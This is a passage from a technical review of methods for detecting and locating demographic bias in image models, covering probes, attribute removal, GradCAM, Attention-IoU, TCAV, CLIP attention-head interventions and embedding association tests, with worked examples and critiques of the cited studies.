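The main objection to treating such results as evidence of bias is that a network need not use everything it encodes. Suppose the second-to-last layer has two units, and the final layer predicts disease from their sum. Every patient in one group produces the activations (3, 1), and every patient in another produces (1, 3). A probe that subtracts the second value from the first gets 2 for one group and −2 for the other, so it identifies the group perfectly. The sum is 4 for everyone, so the group has no effect on the prediction. If the groups had produced (3, 3) and (1, 1) instead, a probe could still identify the group perfectly, but the sums would be 6 and 2, and the prediction would differ between the groups.

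Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity. If a network's final layer uses race, a probe on the layer before it will find race, but the probe will also find race in many networks that don't use it. For other evidence, they trained one network to predict disease, race and sex together. Its AUC for race was on average 0.17 higher than that of a probe on a network trained only to detect disease, so the disease-only network encoded race much less strongly than it could have. Training the network to predict race and sex also didn't improve disease detection.

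They then searched for the directions in which the ordinary detector's activations varied most. The strongest direction separated healthy from sick patients and showed no obvious pattern for race or sex. One exception appeared in the detector's outputs, where scores for fluid around the lungs were shifted slightly for Black patients. The detector was also worse at finding this condition in them. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the network used race but warned that their plots could miss weak links.

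In *Where, why, and how is bias learned in medical image analysis models?* (2024), Stanley and colleagues used synthetic brain scans with known signs of disease and known biases, because nobody can be certain of these in scans of real patients. Some biases changed the shape of the brain and others changed the brightness of the image. The researchers measured how strongly each layer of a convolutional network encoded the disease and the biases. The biases were encoded throughout the network, but stronger encoding did not necessarily lead the network to use a bias as a shortcut. When several biases were present, brightness influenced shortcut learning more than shape did.

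### Removing the information

To find out whether a network uses an attribute, researchers can remove it and see what changes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, did this for 24 patient characteristics, including sex, race, age and 20 illnesses. They used embeddings from six pre-trained image models and predicted ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. For each characteristic $a$, they went through four steps:

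1. Fit a linear regression that predicts the embedding $X$ from $a$.
2. Subtract the predicted part, which leaves $\tilde{X} = X - \hat{X}(a)$. For a characteristic with two values, this roughly amounts to giving both groups the same average embedding.
3. Train a new linear classifier on $\tilde{X}$ to predict the finding.
4. Subtract its AUC from that of a classifier trained on the original $X$. They call the difference dependence.

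Sex was the easiest characteristic to read, with a probe AUC of 0.942, but removing it lowered performance by less than 0.001. Race had a probe AUC of 0.83, and removing it lowered performance by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to read than either (0.774), but removing it caused the largest drop, 0.018. The strength of the association between a characteristic and a finding among these patients explained about half of the variation in dependence. Heart failure often produces fluid visible on an X-ray, while sex has little to do with most of the ten findings.

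These results support the objection, but less fully than they appear to. Kim and colleagues trained a new classifier after each removal, so it could switch to other features with similar information. A near-zero drop in performance therefore shows that a classifier can manage without the linear signal for sex, not that the original classifier ignored it. AUC is also a coarse measure, because scores for one group could rise slightly without much effect on how well the classifier ranks patients overall.

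The removal was also incomplete. A small nonlinear network could still predict sex from the altered embeddings with an AUC of 0.97, and race with 0.91. For example, suppose a single unit gives 9 and 11 for two men and 2 and 8 for two women. Subtracting each group's average leaves −1 and 1 for the men and −3 and 3 for the women. No single cut-off now separates the men from the women, but a probe that uses the distance from zero still can. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the test on five characteristics with a nonlinear removal method. Heart failure and age again mattered most, and sex and race least.

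Removal can also destroy information that the task needs. Removing information about heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and age together reduced the AUC by 0.026. When Kim and colleagues removed only the two heart conditions, the gap in AUC between racial groups widened from 0.071 to 0.079, because the loss of useful signal hurt some groups more than others. A fall in accuracy after a removal is therefore ambiguous unless the researcher also removes something comparable at random. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) included such a control when it switched off components linked to gender.

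Another option is to discourage the network from encoding the attribute in the first place. Wang and colleagues added a second network, the critic, which tried to guess gender from one of the classifier's layers. They then trained the classifier to minimise

$$L_{\text{task}} - w\,L_{\text{critic}}$$

where the first term is the classifier's own error, the second is the critic's error, and $w$ sets how much the critic counts. The classifier thus gained by making the critic fail. With the critic on the last convolutional layer, amplification fell from 9.93 to 4.57 points in COCO and from 20.47 to 6.63 in imSitu. The F1 scores fell by only 1.2 and 2.3 points.

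Covering every person in the COCO images with a black box reduced model leakage to 64.0%, close to the 64.9% reached with the critic, but lowered the F1 score by 12 points. The box also hides objects that people are holding. An attacker could still predict gender better than chance with the people hidden, so some of the gender signal comes from their surroundings.

Training with a critic produces a new network, so it can show that the task needs less information about gender than the original network held, but not that the original network used that information. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown and colleagues use retraining to vary how strongly a model encodes an attribute such as age, and check whether its fairness changes too.

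Activation replacement tests a layer without changing the network's weights. The researcher copies the layer's activations from one run into another, for example from the run on a picture of a woman into the run on a picture of a man, and measures how much the output changes. The copied values may not fit the rest of the second run, so some of the change can come from that mismatch.

*Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied this method to three models that answer questions about images. In the older LLaVA-1.5, the image layers had little influence on gender bias. Replacing their activations had an effect of 0.016 to 0.042, compared with a total effect of about 0.21 for gender and occupation. In a model with a newer image encoder, the effect was 0.053 to 0.105. When the prompt left out the person's occupation, the image layers of one model had more influence than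 any of its language layers.

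## Which image regions, concepts and attention heads a prediction relies on

A network may not use everything it encodes, so researchers also need to measure what a prediction relies on. They can map the image regions that support a prediction, test how a class score responds to a concept such as "female", or divide the score among the network's attention heads. These methods provide different kinds of evidence. An overlap between two region maps is only a correlation. A concept score estimates the effect of a tiny change inside the network, but that change may involve more than the intended concept. Switching off an attention head is a full intervention, so if the prediction changes, the head contributed to it.

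### Mapping image regions with GradCAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a way to map the image regions that support a given class. The method uses the last convolutional layer, whose feature maps respond to complex patterns such as object parts but still preserve their position.

1. Pass the image through the network and record the feature maps $A^k$ and the score $y^c$ for class $c$.
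2. Calculate the gradient, which is how much the score would change if each activation rose slightly.
3. Average the gradient over all $Z$ positions of a feature map. This gives the map's weight: $$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$
4. Add up the feature maps with these weights and replace negative values with zero: $$L^c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

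Suppose an image has four positions and the layer has two feature maps, (3, 1, 0, 0) with a weight of 2 and (0, 1, 2, 0) with a weight of −1. The weighted sum is (6, 1, −2, 0), and setting the negative value to zero gives the final map, (6, 1, 0, 0). The support for the class therefore comes mostly from the first position. Real maps are coarse, with 14 by 14 positions for VGG, a standard classifier of the time.

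Selvaraju and colleagues used GradCAM to find a gender bias in a VGG network trained to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The network classified new pictures from the search engine well but reached only 82% accuracy on a separate test set, where it labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The GradCAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of pictures per class the same, and the retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test set.

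The maps led to a useful fix here, but they only roughly show which regions matter. A more direct test is to cover one patch of the image at a time and record how much the score changes. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation between GradCAM maps and this test was 0.254, where 1 would mean both ranked the regions identically. That was higher than the 0.168 to 0.220 of three older methods, but still weak.

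### Measuring overlap with Attention-IoU

Serianni and colleagues built Attention-IoU to give auditors a number, which they can't get by looking at individual maps. The metric compares two maps and returns a score between 0 and 1. Its name comes from "intersection over union", the standard measure of overlap between two regions. They call GradCAM maps "attention maps", but these don't come from attention layers and are unrelated to the cross-attention maps of image generators.

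Serianni and colleagues also changed GradCAM slightly. For a yes-or-no attribute such as "blond hair", a classifier has a single score, which is positive for yes and negative for no. Ordinary GradCAM shows only the evidence for yes. Their version uses the gradient of the score's absolute value, so the map shows the evidence for whichever answer the classifier gave.

To compare two maps $M_1$ and $M_2$, they first divide each map by the sum of its values, so that it adds up to 1. The normalised maps are $\hat{M}_1$ and $\hat{M}_2$, and the score is

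$$B(M_1, M_2) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} (\hat{M}_1)_{ij}\,(\hat{M}_2)_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} \left(\frac{(\hat{M}_1)_{ij} + (\hat{M}_2)_{ij}}{2}\right)^2}$$

The numerator is large when both maps have high values at the same positions. The denominator serves as the union. Identical maps score 1, and maps with no overlap score 0.

For example, the maps (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) each already add up to 1. They overlap only at the second position, so the numerator is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Their average is (0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0), and the sum of its squares is 0.375, so the Attention-IoU is 0.25/0.375 = 2/3. Ordinary intersection over union would be 1/3, because the maps share one of the three positions they cover, so an Attention-IoU of 2/3 doesn't mean that two-thirds of the regions overlap.

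Normalising makes the score independent of gradient strength, and the score stays the same if both regions grow in proportion. This allows comparisons between attributes of very different size, such as hair and eye colour. But a map can lie entirely within the right region and still score below 1. If the bird covers two positions and the classifier uses only the first, the maps are (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0), and the score is 0.8 even though the classifier ignores the background.

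Serianni and colleagues use the formula to compute two scores, each averaged over all test images. The mask score compares the map for an attribute with a hand-drawn or otherwise known outline, such as that of the bird. The heatmap score compares the map for the target attribute with the map for a protected attribute, such as gender, on the same image.

### Waterbirds

The bird dataset is a good test because the birds' outlines and the dataset's bias are both known. Serianni and colleagues varied the share of training birds shown on their usual background from 50% (no bias) to 100%. They trained 20 networks for each setting and tested them on images with balanced backgrounds.

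As the training bias rose from 50% to 100%, accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background fell from 0.81 to 0.21. The mask score for the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and the background's score rose. Results were similar for a second architecture, EfficientNetV2.

Serianni and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 74% and the mask score by 42%, which doesn't support their claim that the fall in the mask score "almost exactly mirrors" the proportional fall in accuracy. The two measures move in the same direction, which is still a good result, but the mask score can't be used to estimate the size of an accuracy gap. The experiment varied the training data, not the regions that a finished network uses. It therefore shows that biased data changes both the maps and the accuracy, but doesn't establish how much of the lost accuracy comes from the highlighted regions.

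### Faces

The relation between mask score and accuracy largely disappeared in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels per face. Serianni and colleagues found no strong correlation between the mask score and the accuracy of the worst group for 17 attributes that could be matched to an outlined part of the face, such as lipstick to the mouth. Lipstick had fairly high accuracy but a low mask score, because its heatmap also covered the eyes, nose and hair. Its heatmap score with the dataset's "male" label was 0.94, the highest of any attribute.

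Blond hair and wavy hair are a more informative pair because both concern the same part of the image, and the network's predictions for them had similar correlations with its predictions for "male" (0.34 for blond hair and 0.37 for wavy hair, ignoring the sign). An output metric based on these correlations would give them similar scores. But the heatmap score with "male" was 0.72 for blond hair and 0.65 for wavy hair. The main difference was around the eyes and nose, which contributed more to predictions of blond hair than to predictions of wavy hair.

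Serianni and colleagues resampled the training data to test whether the labels explained these overlaps. They varied the correlation between each hair attribute and "male" from −0.5 to −0.1, kept the number of images constant and trained new networks. For wavy hair, the heatmap score fell as the correlation weakened, with a Kendall's τ of 0.785 (τ measures agreement between two rankings, where 1 is perfect). For blond hair, τ was 0.007, so changing the correlation had almost no effect.

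They conclude that blond hair may have a hidden confounder, an unlabelled feature related to both hair colour and gender. If so, rebalancing the data by gender would not remove the overlap. The blond-hair classifier may instead use eyebrow colour, which would be reasonable evidence. The gender classifier also uses the region around the eyes, perhaps for eyebrow shape, so the maps would overlap even though the two classifiers used different features.

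The maps aren't enough to settle this, because they show location but not colour, shape or texture. In one clear false alarm, eyeglasses had a heatmap score of 0.86 with "male", although the two sets of predictions had a correlation of only 0.26. Serianni and colleagues trained separate gender classifiers on people with and without glasses. When everyone wore glasses, the map for gender moved to the mouth. The glasses had evidently been covering the features the gender classifier used, so the high score came from two different features in the same place and not from a bias.

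### Testing concepts

A region map could show that the doctor classifier used faces, but not whether it used their gender. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a test for concepts called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). The user defines the concept with example pictures, and 30 can be enough.

1. Run the examples and a set of random pictures through the network and record the activations of one layer.
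2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. This is a linear probe.
3. Take the direction at right angles to the probe's boundary, pointing towards the concept. This direction, $v$, is the concept activation vector.
4. For each image $x$ of the class under study, calculate how fast the class score rises if the activations move along $v$: $$S(x) = \nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v$$ Here $a(x)$ stands for the activations and $h$ for the rest of the network, which turns them into the class score.
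5. Report the share of images for which $S(x)$ is positive. This is the TCAV score.

A score near 1 means the concept raises the class score on almost every image, and a score near 0 usually means the concept lowers it. According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), one simpler way to find $v$ is to subtract the average activations of the random pictures from the average activations of the concept pictures.

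Unlike a probe, TCAV can distinguish an attribute that a network uses from one that it only encodes. The disease detector in the earlier example adds two activations. The groups first produced (3, 1) and (1, 3), so the direction from the second group to the first is (2, −2). Moving along it raises one activation as much as it lowers the other, so $S$ is 2 − 2 = 0. When the groups produced (3, 3) and (1, 1), the direction was (2, 2), so $S$ is 4 for every patient and the TCAV score is 1.

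Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two older ImageNet classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3, neither of which had gender or race among its classes. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and the score for "ping-pong ball" was sensitive to one racial group, more strongly in layers close to the output.

Nobody knows the right answer for aprons, so Kim and colleagues also built a case in which they could approximate it. They wrote captions such as "cab" onto pictures of cabs, cucumbers and zebras, and trained four networks with captions of varying reliability. They then tested the networks without captions, where a network should do well only if it had used the picture. The TCAV scores agreed closely with this test. For cabs, the picture mattered more than the caption in all four networks. For cucumbers, the picture's score and the accuracy without captions both rose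 as the captions became less reliable.

People who looked at region maps for the same networks did much worse. Kim and colleagues showed 50 people two kinds of map, neither of them GradCAM, and asked how important the picture and the caption were to the network. The participants identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

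### What a concept score can get wrong

A TCAV score is valid only if the direction used for a concept represents that concept alone. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Elements, a dataset of simple coloured and patterned shapes. In one version, only triangles could be red. A network trained on it to recognise striped triangles had high TCAV scores for stripes and triangles, as it should, but also for red.

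Nicolson and colleagues consider it unlikely that the network used red, because it recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set. They attribute the score to entanglement, meaning that the direction for red also pointed partly towards triangles. Recognising every striped triangle doesn't rule out the use of red, though. Red always indicated a triangle in this dataset, so a network could have treated it as additional evidence without making any mistakes. Still, the directions for red and triangle became more similar as the two features occurred together more often. Entanglement could also affect the result for aprons. If the example pictures of women show kitchens more often than the random pictures do, the direction for "female" will partly represent kitchens.

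The result can also depend on the layer tested. In another Elements network, which recognised solid red squares, the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although probes detected shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer. Nicolson and colleagues scored agreement between layers from 0 to 1. The score was 0.5 or lower for 23% of the combinations of concept and class in Elements and for 14% in an ImageNet classifier. They recommend testing several layers and checking whether related concepts have the expected directions.

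The comparison images also affect the result. Nicolson and colleagues tried to find directions in a skin cancer classifier for features that doctors look for in moles. When they used random skin images for comparison, the probes were right only 50% to 65% of the time, so they had to use images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature. The concept's position in the example images can matter too. If the stripes are always on the left, the resulting direction represents stripes on the left rather than stripes in general.

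Another problem is that TCAV counts only whether $S(x)$ is positive. A concept that raises every score by a tiny amount gets a TCAV score of 1, just like one that dominates the prediction. If a concept has no influence, chance determines the result. In the disease example, the true direction was (2, −2). With a limited number of pictures, the estimate might be (2.1, −2), which gives $S$ = 0.1 for every patient and a TCAV score of 1. It could equally be (1.9, −2), which gives $S$ = −0.1 and a score of 0. More pictures bring $S$ closer to zero but do not make its sign more predictable.

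Kim and colleagues guarded against this by repeating the test, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discarding concepts whose average score did not differ significantly from 0.5. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, offer a cheaper correction. They use all the pictures to find a single direction and estimate how much $S(x_i)$ would vary with a different sample of pictures. If $\tau_i$ is the standard deviation of this variation for image $i$, the new score is

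$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\frac{S(x_i)}{\tau_i}\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of images and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. With $\tau$ = 0.2, the two estimates in the example would give 0.69 and 0.31 in place of 1 and 0, while the clear case with $S$ = 4 would still give practically 1. Under the assumptions that Schnoor and colleagues make, each term is the probability that the concept's true influence on that image is positive.

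The correction reduces the instability but doesn't remove it. According to the same analysis, if a concept has no influence, its new score for a single image is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Schnoor and colleagues also describe a more cautious setting, which keeps scores closer to 0.5 by dividing $S(x_i)/\tau_i$ by a constant. Neither setting helps with entanglement, because estimating a direction more accurately doesn't separate the concepts mixed in it.

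TCAV therefore provides limited causal evidence. The gradient describes how the class score would respond to a change in the activations, but that change is infinitely small, may produce activations that no real image would, and may involve more than the named concept. Changing the concept in the image itself, as Kim and colleagues did by removing the captions, is a stronger test where possible.

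### Dividing a CLIP prediction among attention heads

CLIP can classify birds without training on Waterbirds. It compares the embedding of a picture with the text embeddings of "A photo of a landbird" and "A photo of a waterbird" and chooses the closer one. In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of the image encoder that make it confuse the bird with the background.

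They used CLIP models whose image encoder is a transformer. It cuts the image into patches, and each of its layers contains several attention heads. A head gathers information from the patches and adds a vector to a running total, which eventually becomes the image embedding. Because the embedding is a sum, so is its similarity to a text. If $z_h$ is the vector from head $h$, after conversion to the space that images and texts share, and $t$ stands for a text embedding, the head's contribution to "landbird" over "waterbird" is

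$$c_h = z_h \cdot (t_{\text{landbird}} - t_{\text{waterbird}})$$

Suppose, for a landbird over water, a head that responds to habitats contributes −3, a head that responds to the bird's shape contributes +2, and everything else adds +0.5. The total is −0.5, so CLIP chooses "waterbird". If the habitat head contributed nothing, the total would be +2.5 and CLIP would choose "landbird".

To find the heads responsible, Yeo and colleagues used only pictures with a mismatched background, such as landbirds over water. They separated the pictures CLIP classified correctly from those it got wrong, and noted which head contributed most to each prediction. A head that was the top contributor more often in wrong predictions than in correct ones probably carries the spurious attribute, and a head with the opposite pattern probably carries information about the bird.

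This is only a correlation, so they intervened on the heads. They replaced the vector of each suspected background head with its average over the dataset, which removes what the head adds for a particular picture. Separately, they strengthened the bird heads along directions that represent differences between the two classes, which GPT-4o supplied as short texts. The table shows accuracy on Waterbirds for the worst combination of bird and background.

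| CLIP model | Unchanged (%) | Background heads averaged (%) | Bird heads strengthened (%) | Both (%) | Both, on random heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (smallest) | 49.7 | 62.5 | 67.3 | 73.3 | 36.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 44.5 | 51.8 | 72.9 | 74.6 | 15.2 |
| ViT-H/14 (largest) | 50.3 | 60.5 | 69.7 | 71.3 | 43.1 |

Averaging the background heads raised worst-group accuracy by 7 to 13 points. This is the best evidence that those heads contributed to CLIP's errors, because averaging only removes information. Most of the improvement in ViT-L/14 came from strengthening the bird heads, which shows that CLIP can do better when those heads are strengthened but doesn't show that the background heads caused its errors.

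The control with random heads combined strengthening and averaging, so the drop in accuracy may come from strengthening the wrong heads rather than from averaging them. A proper control for the second column would average the same number of random heads without strengthening any.

The intervention is also narrower than switching off a head in a running network. Yeo and colleagues changed the vectors just before adding them up, which removed a head's direct contribution but not any influence it had on later layers.

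### Heads that encode the background and heads that misuse it

Yeo and colleagues repeated the search with a task in which CLIP had to identify the background and ignore the bird. In ViT-B/16, the new search found a different head. Averaging the heads from the new search reduced CLIP's ability to recognise backgrounds much more than averaging the original heads did. Averaging the original heads also had little effect when CLIP had to name both the bird and the background.

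They interpret the new heads as encoding the background and the old ones as linking it to the type of bird. If they are right, an auditor who searched for the heads with the most information about the background would have switched off the wrong ones.

Yeo and colleagues found that gender didn't separate in this way, because the same heads encoded gender and linked it to occupations. They used artificial pictures of men and women in 177 occupations and measured the difference in accuracy between the genders. For the ten most biased occupations, averaging the gender heads reduced the accuracy gap from 74.0 to 43.9 points in the smallest model and from 67.7 to 59.5 in the largest. Strengthening the occupation heads as well reduced the gaps to 10.0 and 27.4.

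The control weakens this result, because the same combined treatment applied to random heads also reduced the gaps, to 30.5 points in the smallest model and 33.4 in the largest. In the largest model, choosing gender heads instead of random ones made a difference of only 6 points. Disturbing random heads may narrow the gap by lowering accuracy for the gender that CLIP recognised well, without improving the model. A fair test of gender heads would need to report accuracy for both groups as well as the gap.

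The search for attention heads also depends on good labels. When Yeo and colleagues used all pictures instead of only those with mismatched backgrounds, the method confused attention heads for birds with those for backgrounds in ViT-B/16, and worst-group accuracy after the treatment was 15%. The same model reached 61.8% when CLIP predicted the background labels, compared with 73.3% with the true labels. The background heads found on Waterbirds helped little on a dataset of animals in unusual habitats, where the treatment raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.1 points.

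Yeo and colleagues leave diffusion models to future work. The heads they found are in CLIP's image encoder, but text-to-image systems that use CLIP take their prompt embeddings from its text encoder. An auditor of such a system would have to repeat the search in the text encoder, using prompts instead of images and without correct answers to distinguish good predictions from bad ones.

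## Association tests on embeddings

Association tests need no correct answers because they use embeddings, not predictions. They measure stereotyped associations, such as whether a model places men nearer to offices and women nearer to homes. They don't establish whether the model's predictions depend on those associations.

### How the test works

Association tests on embeddings are based on the Implicit Association Test from psychology, in which people sort words or pictures as fast as they can. People are quicker when they have to label flowers as pleasant and insects as unpleasant than the other way round, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of how closely people link the ideas. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016; final version 2017) introduced the Word Embedding Association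 Test (WEAT), which replaces reaction time with cosine similarity.

The test compares two sets of targets, $X$ and $Y$, such as two groups of occupations, with two sets of attributes, $A$ and $B$, such as words for men and words for women.

1. Calculate the association score of each target $w$: $$s(w) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$
2. Add up the scores in each target set and subtract. This gives the test statistic: $$S = \sum_{x \in X} s(x) - \sum_{y \in Y} s(y)$$
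3. Divide the same targets into two equal sets in every other possible way and recalculate $S$. The p-value is the share of divisions with a larger $S$ than the real one.
4. Take the average score of each target set, $\bar{s}_X$ and $\bar{s}_Y$, and divide the difference by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of all the scores. This gives the effect size: $$d = \frac{\bar{s}_X - \bar{s}_Y}{\sigma}$$

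Suppose "engineer" is (0.8, 0.6), "man" is (1, 0) and "woman" is (0, 1). All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarities of "engineer" to "man" and "woman" are 0.8 and 0.6, and its association score is the difference, 0.2. Suppose "programmer" scores 0.4, "teacher" 0 and "nurse" −0.2. With "engineer" and "programmer" as $X$ and the other two as $Y$, $S$ is 0.6 − (−0.2) = 0.8. The average scores of $X$ and $Y$ are 0.3 and −0.1, the standard deviation of all four scores is 0.224, and $d$ is 0.4/0.224 = 1.79.

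By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, and $d$ can't exceed 2. But even a very large effect may not be statistically significant if the test uses few words. Four words can be divided between two equal sets in only six ways. The real division is one of the six, so even if no other division gives a larger $S$, a cautious p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tested GloVe, a set of word embeddings trained on 840 billion words of web text. Flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were, with an effect size of 1.50. European American names were also closer to pleasant words than African American names were (1.41), and male names were closer to career words and female names to family words (1.81). A related score of gender association for 50 occupations had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of workers in each occupation who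 were women. The embeddings reflected accurate employment statistics as well as prejudice, and an association score can't separate the two.

### From words to pictures

In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, Steed and Caliskan (2020) applied the same formulas to pictures. Their Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT) represents "pleasant", for example, by photographs of things such as a sunset. They took pictures from the original psychological tests, an image dataset and Google Images, and ran 15 tests on two models trained without labels on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures. iGPT is a transformer trained to predict the next pixel, and SimCLRv2 is a convolutional network trained to recognise altered copies of the same picture. The table shows some of the results. A positive $d$ means that the first group is nearer to the first attribute.

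| Targets | Attributes | Pictures per target | iGPT, $d$ (p) | SimCLRv2, $d$ (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 35 | 0.34 (0.07) | 1.69 (<0.001) |
| Men, women | Career, family | 40 | 0.62 (<0.01) | 0.74 (<0.001) |
| Men, women | Science, liberal arts | 40 | 0.44 (0.02) | −0.10 (0.67) |
| White, Black people | Tools, modern weapons | 6 | 0.88 (0.06) | 1.28 (0.01) |
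| Light, dark skin | Pleasant, unpleasant | 7 | 1.26 (<0.01) | −0.19 (0.71) |
| European, African Americans | Pleasant, unpleasant | 6 | −0.62 (0.85) | −0.57 (0.83) |

Eight of the 15 tests gave a significant result in at least one model. Steed and Caliskan used a lenient threshold of p < 0.1, so about three of the 30 combinations of test and model should be significant by chance. In fact, 13 were significant, so chance can't explain most of the findings. They also shuffled the flower and insect pictures and their attributes 1,000 times, and 10.3% of the shuffled tests passed the threshold, close to the expected 10%.

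The choice of pictures is a bigger problem. With six pictures per group, iGPT's effect size for European and African Americans was −0.62, which is opposite to the human bias but not significant. Steed and Caliskan then collected new pictures for tests that combined race and gender. With 40 pictures each of White and Black people, the effect size in the same model was 1.16 (p < 0.001). The new pictures also reduced the effect size for the association between men and science from 0.44 to 0.00. The p-value doesn't account for the choice of pictures, because the permutation test only shuffles the chosen pictures between the sets.

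Test results also depend on which layer the embeddings come from. Steed and Caliskan used a middle layer of iGPT because its embeddings were best for recognising objects. They found very little significant bias in the features the model uses to predict the next pixel. Yet when iGPT completed cropped portraits from the neck down, 52.5% of the completions for women showed a bikini or low-cut top, while 7.5% of those for men were shirtless or showed a low-cut top. The sample was only five faces per gender, with eight completions each, but it shows that a low score at one layer is weak evidence about the pictures a model will produce.

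Some associations may come from the pictures themselves. *Privacy-preserving Object Detection* (2021) found significant results for some combinations of race and gender even in a network with random weights, and concluded that they were probably false positives. These results may also reflect real differences between the pictures, such as brightness, that almost any network preserves. *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (Brinkmann, Swoboda and Bartelt, 2023) linked many of the apparent biases in early layers, such as those about skin tone and weight, to low-level features like pixel brightness. An untrained network is therefore as useful a control for association tests as it is for probes.

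Brinkmann and colleagues also ran the 15 tests on six vision transformers that had learned from unlabelled images in different ways. All six associated men with careers and women with family, with effect sizes from 0.14 to 1.41. Other results changed direction between models. In the test of European and Native Americans, the effect size was 0.84 in DINO and −1.15 in MAE, although both had learned from the same image collection. Even the test of flowers and insects, which is meant to check that the method works, gave −1.02 in one model and −1.15 in another. If a model's embeddings don't place flowers nearer than insects to pleasant pictures, it is hard to interpret how they associate social groups with pleasantness.

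### Do transformers amplify gender bias more?

*Biased Attention* (Mandal, Leavy and Little, 2023) uses association scores to compare architectures. Unlike a convolutional network, a vision transformer can relate distant patches of an image from its first layer. Mandal and colleagues argue that this gives transformers more cues to a person's gender.

They took four convolutional networks and four vision transformers, all pre-trained on ImageNet, and trained them further to sort Google pictures into CEOs, engineers, nurses and school teachers. One training set had equal numbers of men and women in each job. In the other, 90% of the CEOs and engineers were men and 90% of the nurses and teachers were women. Repeating the training five times for each network and training set produced 80 trained networks.

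For each job, Mandal and colleagues then averaged the association scores of a few pictures, using ten pictures of men and ten of women as attributes. The job pictures showed equal numbers of men and women, so an unbiased network should score close to zero. In a second version, black boxes covered the faces. The table gives the sum of the absolute values of the four jobs' scores.

| Training data | Faces in job pictures | Convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
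|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed | Visible | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Balanced | Visible | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Skewed | Covered | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Balanced | Covered | 0.79 | 0.44 |

The transformers scored higher than the convolutional networks in three of the four comparisons and lower in the fourth. Mandal and colleagues conclude that the transformers amplify gender bias more. They measure this against the convolutional networks' score, not against the bias in the training data. Balanced training should also have lowered the convolutional networks' score for covered faces, but raised it from 0.60 to 0.79. Mandal and colleagues suggest possible reasons but say they aren't sure.

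An output metric showed the same trend. On balanced test pictures, training on skewed rather than balanced data lowered accuracy by 0.11 on average for the convolutional networks and 0.17 for the transformers. But the families overlapped, since the drop for ResNet152, a convolutional network, was 0.18.

The experiment did not separate the effect of architecture from that of training. Mandal and colleagues retrained every layer of the transformers but only the last two blocks of the convolutional networks, which gave the transformers more opportunity to learn the skew. The transformers also seem to have learned the task less well. The reported absolute and percentage drops imply that, after balanced training, the transformers classified only about 42% to 48% of the pictures correctly, compared with 54% to 74% for the convolutional networks.

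Scores from different models are not on a common scale. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) proves that the highest possible association score depends on how far apart a model places the two attribute sets. If a model places "man" at (1, 0) and "woman" at (0, 1), no word can score above 1.41. If another model places "woman" at (0.8, 0.6) instead, the limit is 0.63. A model that separates men from women more sharply can therefore score higher for every job, even if it links the jobs no more closely to gender. This may partly explain the transformers' higher scores.

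CLIP allows a fairer comparison, because OpenAI trained versions with both kinds of image encoder on the same data and objective. Mandal and colleagues used two convolutional and two transformer versions to assign pictures of men and women to 100 occupations. The three most common occupations made up 52.5% of the predictions for women with convolutional encoders and 59% with transformers. For men, the shares were 46.5% and 48%. The difference is in the same direction as before but much smaller, and it comes from only four models.

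A larger study, *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025), ran 26 association tests on 131 CLIP models. The training dataset predicted the effect size, while architecture, model size and dataset size had no significant effect. Models trained on data that a neural network had filtered for quality had effect sizes 0.61 higher than models trained on CC12M, a dataset whose creators had replaced people's names with a generic word. Only 17 of the 131 models had convolutional image encoders, and the tests measured associations with pleasantness rather than occupations, so the study could have missed a modest effect like the one in *Biased Attention*. Still, the evidence does not support a general claim that transformers amplify gender bias more than convolutional networks do.

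### What the effect size leaves out

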